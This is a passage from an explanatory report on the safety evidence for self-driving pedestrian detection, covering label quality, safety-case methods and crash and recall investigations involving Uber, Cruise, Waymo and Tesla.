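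A manual search of 2,000 random frames, which would contain about 100 such appearances, would show that the count is far too low, though people overlook dark figures too. The list of combinations may also be incomplete. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify every relevant property of an open road. They recommend recording in many real situations, partly to capture details nobody thought to specify. A large unlabelled collection helps capture them, but the unexpected objects in it still need correct labels.

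Automatic labels most directly weaken the claim that the data is accurate. Hawkins and colleagues suggest supporting this claim by having several people agree on each label, having experts check a sample, and using diverse sources of data. Agreement between several runs of one model is very weak evidence of accuracy. How people reach agreement also matters. Their guidance cites a study of eye scans in which three specialists settled the labels first by majority vote and then by adjudication. Switching to the adjudicated labels reduced the same model's errors by 30 per cent.

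The developer could claim that errors in its training labels do little harm, rather than that the labels are accurate. To test this, it could have people correct the labels in 5,000 of the night frames, retrain the detector and see whether it misses fewer pedestrians on a human-labelled test set. The corrections would take about 420 hours if every box had to be redrawn, at a minute per box and five pedestrians per frame. If the miss rate hardly changes, the errors may be harmless, or 5,000 corrected frames among a million may be too few to change what the detector learns. Correcting most of the frames from one condition would make the result more convincing.

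Balance concerns how often each group appears in the data. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a model for detecting acute kidney failure in which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. SMIRK's researchers could set the balance by script. Half of their data shows adult men, who account for 57 per cent of the pedestrians killed in Sweden. They could not include girls or female road workers because the simulator had none.

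The invented developer can count only the people who are labelled. Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians are children, and the labelling model finds half of them but 95 per cent of adults. Children then make up only 2.7 per cent of the labelled pedestrians. Showing the network each labelled child twice as often would roughly restore the balance, but it would add none of the children the labelling model misses. The developer could add some of them by paying people to label frames recorded near schools. However, these frames would mostly show groups of children in daylight and might not help the detector find a child alone at dusk.

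The test set's independence matters most, because a sound test can reveal the harm done by bad training labels. Hiding the test set from the developers is not enough if the same model labels both the training and test sets. Even if humans label the test set, the million unlabelled frames may include other frames from the same drives, so the detector may already have trained on the people who appear in the test images. A foundation model may also have trained on those images if they are public.

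The developer can prevent some of this by setting aside whole drives, or preferably whole cities, before it trains or labels anything, and having a separate team label them without automatic suggestions. The two sets of labels can still share errors if that team overlooks the same dark figures as the labelling model.

### Whether safety cases hide contrary evidence

People who write a safety case usually want it approved, so critics worry that they collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The SMIRK safety case suggests that this can happen even when the writers act in good faith. Borg and colleagues published all the numbers needed to work out that SMIRK often missed the construction worker at close range, but still concluded that it met its requirements. They had looked for problems in the results for children, found those results acceptable, and apparently did not examine the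 results for adults as closely.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to correct this by making objections part of the case. As Chen and colleagues explain, developers record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. They must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is confidence that no credible new information would overturn. Developers can hardly reach that for a detector that may encounter a new kind of vehicle next year, but trying could still expose weak arguments.

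The method also sorts the steps of an argument into five kinds. For the invented detector, the developer might first make "safe for pedestrians" more concrete by restating it as a maximum miss rate at night. The developer might then split this into separate claims for adults and children, calculate what detecting 300 people without a miss would prove, and attach the test report.

The fifth kind of step substitutes one claim for another, and it is the one where reference labels matter. The report shows that the detector found all the labelled pedestrians, but the safety claim is about all real pedestrians. To justify the substitution, the developer needs an extra statement, called a side claim, that almost every real pedestrian is labelled.

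An obvious defeater is that the annotators and the detector both overlook people in dark clothing. The developer could answer it with thermal images of the same streets. If the thermal camera is reliable only up to 40 metres, the defeater still applies to people between 40 and 60 metres away. The developer then has to collect better evidence, reduce the distance in its claim or record the remaining doubt for the assessor.

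There is little evidence yet on how well using defeaters works in practice. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0, list confirmation bias, the handling of defeaters and the measurement of confidence among its unsolved problems. Developers have to think of the defeaters, and those who believe in their product may think of weak ones. The Bosch list of safety concerns would be a good starting point for choosing defeaters. To test the method fairly, researchers could plant known faults in several safety cases, ask some reviewers to use defeaters and others not to, and compare how many faults each group found.

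SMIRK had a good deal of independent review, the more traditional remedy. Reviewers formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. They first worked alone, and the team then used the overlap between their findings to estimate how much work remained. The same method can estimate how many pedestrians two annotators both missed, and it has the same weakness here, since reviewers may all overlook the same fault. A separate company ran the verification tests, and the safety case was peer reviewed with the paper. The conflict between the 1 and 3 per cent limits remained after all of this. This is only one, relatively harmless case, but it shows that reviewers can miss a plain inconsistency in a requirement. Readers can find it because the researchers published their full results, which carmakers rarely have to do.

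The third remedy is to attach indicators to the claims and measure them while the cars are driving, so that data from the road can show when a claim is wrong. In a real version of SMIRK, the developer could count how often the car rejects an object as unfamiliar when the object's radar signature resembles a human body. A high count near roadworks would have revealed the problem with construction workers. The developer in the invented example could review a random sample of the solid objects that its lidar reports but its camera detector does not, and count the pedestrians among them.

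The research on crash recordings that the European Commission presented supports using live indicators to warn of a collision, but not to find pedestrians the car never detected. Indicators also produce evidence only once cars are on the road, where the people the cars miss are already at risk. Developers should therefore decide in advance which result would make them withdraw a claim. If the invented developer claims a miss rate below 1 per cent and a review of 300 pedestrians finds twelve misses, it should not be able to dismiss those twelve as unusual afterwards.

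## What crashes, recalls and fleet records show

Crashes on public roads can contradict a self-driving car's safety case. Official reports describe what a car detected before a failure and what it did next. These details are often enough to distinguish a perception fault from a fault in prediction (estimating where other road users will go) or planning (choosing the car's own path), but they rarely show whether a shortage of labels caused the fault.

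### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes but does not regulate carmakers, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reported that the road was dry and lit by street lights, and that a human operator was in the driver's seat.

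The car's radar first registered the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle, according to Fortune (2019). The car was travelling at roughly 43 miles per hour, so it was more than 100 metres away. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. None of the resulting predictions put her in the car's path. When the software classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, and when it classified her as an unknown object, it predicted that she would stay where she was.

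Each time the class changed, the software also treated her as a new object and lost the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. If each position estimate is off by about 30 centimetres, two estimates a tenth of a second apart give her speed with an error of about 4 metres per second, roughly three times walking pace. Taking the estimates one second apart reduces the error to about 0.4 metres per second. Software that repeatedly discards earlier positions may therefore never detect that someone is walking.

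The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car was then about 23 metres away, roughly the distance it needed to stop on a dry road with immediate full braking.

Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the classes the software tried, but IEEE Spectrum reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing. IEEE Spectrum's account fits better with the NTSB finding, quoted in Fortune, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

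If so, more labelled pedestrians would not have helped, because the design ruled out the right answer. A test that only checked whether the system reported an object would probably have counted her as detected in most frames. To catch this fault, engineers need reference labels that follow each person over time, so they can compare the predicted path with the actual one.

### Objects that the car detected but handled wrongly

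Two collisions in San Francisco in 2023 involved cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. In March, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The fault was mainly in prediction. Cruise explained in its recall report that the car had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, which it could no longer see, although the rear section was directly ahead.

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A developer could hardly fix this perception fault by labelling more recordings, since almost none show a person under the car. A rule that the car must stay where it is after hitting anyone would be more reliable.

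Waymo recalled 672 cars in 2024 after one drove into a utility pole in Phoenix. The car's perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do. A correct bounding-box label doesn't include that score, so training on thousands of labelled poles might not have prevented the crash. In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. These are thin and easy to miss, so a detection fault is more plausible than in the pole crash.

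Flooded roads exposed a clearer planning fault. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. According to NHTSA, the company's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on where the cars could operate and to update their maps. This reduced the operational design domain while Waymo worked on the software.

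### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on to clear the way.

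The car had to recognise the bus to respond as it did, so more labelled buses would probably not have prevented this. The new version could have passed every perception test the old one passed.

Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

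A self-driving car passed another school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. The worker's answer was in effect a wrong label. A developer that stores such answers and uses them for training or testing has to check them like any other labels.

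On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents came after the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation.

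The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. These cameras are a good independent check because they share no software or labels with the robotaxi. Austin's school district documented 19 violations in all. NHTSA opened its original investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. Pedestrians don't carry such cameras, so there is usually no outside record when a car drives past a pedestrian without detecting them.

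### Construction zones and failures that come in groups

In July 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it does not establish whether perception or planning was at fault. In six events in Phoenix in April, the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps, which suggests a perception failure. In seven events in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane, which could be a failure of either perception or planning.

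The 13 events happened on only three dates, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same roadworks. Clustering like this makes any crash rate calculated from a fleet more uncertain than it would be if the events were independent. For 13 independent events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 7 to 22, so the top is about three times the bottom. If there were only three independent occasions, the interval for the expected number of occasions runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and the top is 14 times the bottom.

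Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and added precautions before the May events, which occurred in another region. By 29 June it had updated every affected car. But in November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and issued another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy.

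It issued a second recall the same day, after a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Federal investigators are also examining why a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Until they report, outsiders can't tell whether the car detected the child late or reacted late.

### The Tesla investigation into poor visibility

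Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when needed, so it is not an automated driving system (ADS). It relies entirely on cameras. Since Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, a runtime monitor has been meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes identified during the investigation, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle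 ahead or never detected it. The detector and its monitor therefore both failed, which is a risk whenever they rely on the same cameras.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024. Tesla's own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) and was apparently still open in autumn 2026. Crashes since then have been hard to interpret. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly admitted to being asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal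 crashes*, identify further deaths in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

### Fleet crash rates and their benchmarks

Tesla claims that its cars travel between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles on FSD for each crash that sets off an airbag. It puts the US average at one comparable crash per 699,000 miles, which makes FSD seven to eight times better. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) adds a fairer comparison, to manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. These cars travel about 2.1 million miles per crash, so FSD is only 2.4 to 2.7 times better than them. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and may prefer to use it on easy roads.

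Two US senators raise further objections in a letter to NHTSA, many of them from a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They write that Tesla compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with a national count of crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes milder crashes. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's figures would therefore leave out a crash if the driver took control six seconds before it. They might also leave out a crash violent enough to destroy the car's data connection.

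The two senators are critics of the company, but these objections concern definitions that anyone can check. Even with perfect definitions, the figures would measure how safely a driver and a computer drive together. If FSD misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the trip still counts as safe for FSD.

Waymo's figures are more informative about the technology because nobody sits at the wheel. Its chief safety officer claimed in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Earlier that year, Waymo's researchers reported a 92 per cent reduction, about the same ratio, in a published comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles.

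Such a ratio can rest on few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 96 pedestrian injury crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had eight. The ratio is 12, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 28. Even a ratio of 6 would be impressive. Estimating the 96 is the harder problem. People often don't report minor injuries to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report their crashes, so researchers must estimate how many human crashes went unreported. They must also match the human data to the streets and times of day on which robotaxis drive. When a company's own employees make these choices, outsiders should repeat the calculation with different choices.

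Outsiders often can't calculate crash rates for other companies. The senators note that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how many miles they drive, so its crash reports alone aren't enough.

A low rate of pedestrian injuries is good evidence that the sensors, networks and planner work well together where the fleet drives. It doesn't show how well the camera detector would work without the lidar, or how many labels either of them needed.

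### How fleets find failures to label

A fleet records far more than people can label, so software usually selects which clips to upload. Typical triggers are hard braking, a driver taking over, a disagreement between sensors or a call to a remote worker. People or a larger model label the uploaded clips. The developer can then search its other recordings for similar scenes, label some of those, and retrain the detector.

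Event-triggered uploads work much better for perception failures that make the car or driver react. Suppose a developer's fleet fails to detect 2,000 pedestrians in time in one month. Half of them step out from behind parked vans. The detector finds them late, and in 60 per cent of cases the car brakes hard enough to trigger an upload, which gives 600 clips. The other half wear dark clothing at night, and the detector never finds them. The car usually passes without reacting. A test driver takes over and triggers an upload in only 2 per cent of these cases, which gives 20 clips.

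People in dark clothing account for half of the misses but only 3 per cent of the uploaded ones. The next version of the detector will therefore get 30 times as many new examples of the misses that readily trigger uploads as of those that rarely do. The developer could correct for this by weighting the clips, but it would first need to know that only 2 per cent of the night-time misses trigger an upload. To measure that rate, it has to find misses that triggered nothing, using either randomly chosen clips that people label from scratch or an outside source such as the cameras on school buses.

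Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. These labels were attached to crash records and are separate from the labels used to train perception.

Triggers can also make a system look worse than it is. The senators' letter cites former Tesla labellers who described clips of cars hitting a concrete wall and nearly striking children. These accounts are good evidence that such events happened. But if software selects clips because something went wrong, labellers see far more failures per mile than a typical driver does, so their impressions are a poor guide to how common failures are.

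### What investigators would need to know about the labels

Waymo's reports on school buses and construction zones contain no information about training data or labels, and the field for describing the cause is empty in both. If a car drives past a sign for a closed ramp, an observer on the street can't tell why. The developer may have labelled too few such signs, its annotators may have overlooked them, the camera may have had a poor view, or the software may have detected the sign without responding to it.

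NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, shows what information a regulator can request. For two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor, NHTSA wants the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and the dates when Tesla changed the data. It also wants the monitor's correct warnings, false alarms and misses, and the threshold for a warning. For later updates that reduced false alarms, Tesla must explain whether it adjusted thresholds, added data or improved labels, and whether misses then increased. The reply was due on 12 August, but Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential.

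The answers to NHTSA's questions could show whether Tesla had very few examples of glare, but they would reveal less about the quality of the labels. In its letter, NHTSA doesn't ask whether people or models made the labels, or whether the test labels came from an independent source. It does request ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. If all ten for a condition are correctly labelled, NHTSA can rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent. The sample also leaves out the most worrying errors, foggy scenes labelled as clear, because those are not filed under fog. A random sample of all the training data would be more useful.

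To establish that scarce labels caused a crash, investigators would need the original sensor data, the exact version of the network and a record of its training data. The developer could then train two new versions, one with 5,000 extra labels from similar scenes and one with 5,000 from ordinary driving, and run both on the recording of the crash. If only the first version detects the pedestrian, and the result holds when the developer repeats the training from different random starting points, a shortage of relevant labels very likely contributed. If both detect her, the original miss may have been partly due to chance. None of the public reports on the failures described here includes such an experiment.

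Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping recordings and training methods secret, but they could publish much of the rest. Competitors would gain little from knowing the number of labelled people in each condition, the share that humans labelled, or the estimated omission rate. The senators write that only Tesla regularly redacts details of its reported crashes, which suggests that most companies can accept more openness.

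### Whether a good road record is enough

High mileage doesn't show that a self-driving system can handle rare events safely, because a fleet can drive past a rare event without detecting it, and a recording does little to improve the detector until someone labels it correctly. Some developers argue that experience on the road is enough to show that their systems are safe. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare".

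A better version of the argument relies on results, and it is convincing for common types of injury as long as the car doesn't change. If robotaxis have driven 100 million miles and injured a tenth as many pedestrians as human drivers would have, there seems little reason to care how the company labelled its data. The record includes every kind of pedestrian the cars met, even kinds no auditor thought to check. A developer with excellent paperwork could still have a dangerous car.

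But the car's software changes. Waymo widely deployed the release that introduced its school bus fault in mid-September 2025, and began replacing it on 5 November, about 50 days later. If each of the 3,067 cars drove 100 miles a day, that version covered about 15 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates above about 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The good record of earlier versions gave no warning of the fault. Since the fault caused no collisions, even the later injury record would not have revealed it.

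A fleet's crash record also depends on where and when its cars drove. Suppose a fleet drives 2 per cent of its miles in heavy rain, where it crashes ten times as often as in dry weather. Its overall crash rate is only 18 per cent above its dry-weather rate, a difference that could easily go unnoticed. If the fleet expands to a city where 20 per cent of driving is in heavy rain, the same cars and software will crash about 2.4 times as often as before.

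The other objection is that a fleet has a safety record only after people have shared the road with its cars and borne the risk. A new company has no record, and it is also the kind of company most likely to save money on labels. Before its first car drives without a human driver, its tests and the labels behind them are the main evidence anyone has.

The safety record of earlier versions can still count as evidence, depending on what an update changed. Nearly all of the record still applies if the update changed only the voice that greets passengers, but much less applies if the developer relabelled a million frames with a new model and retrained its pedestrian detector. An authority that wants to give a company credit for its record therefore has to know what changed between versions, including the labels.
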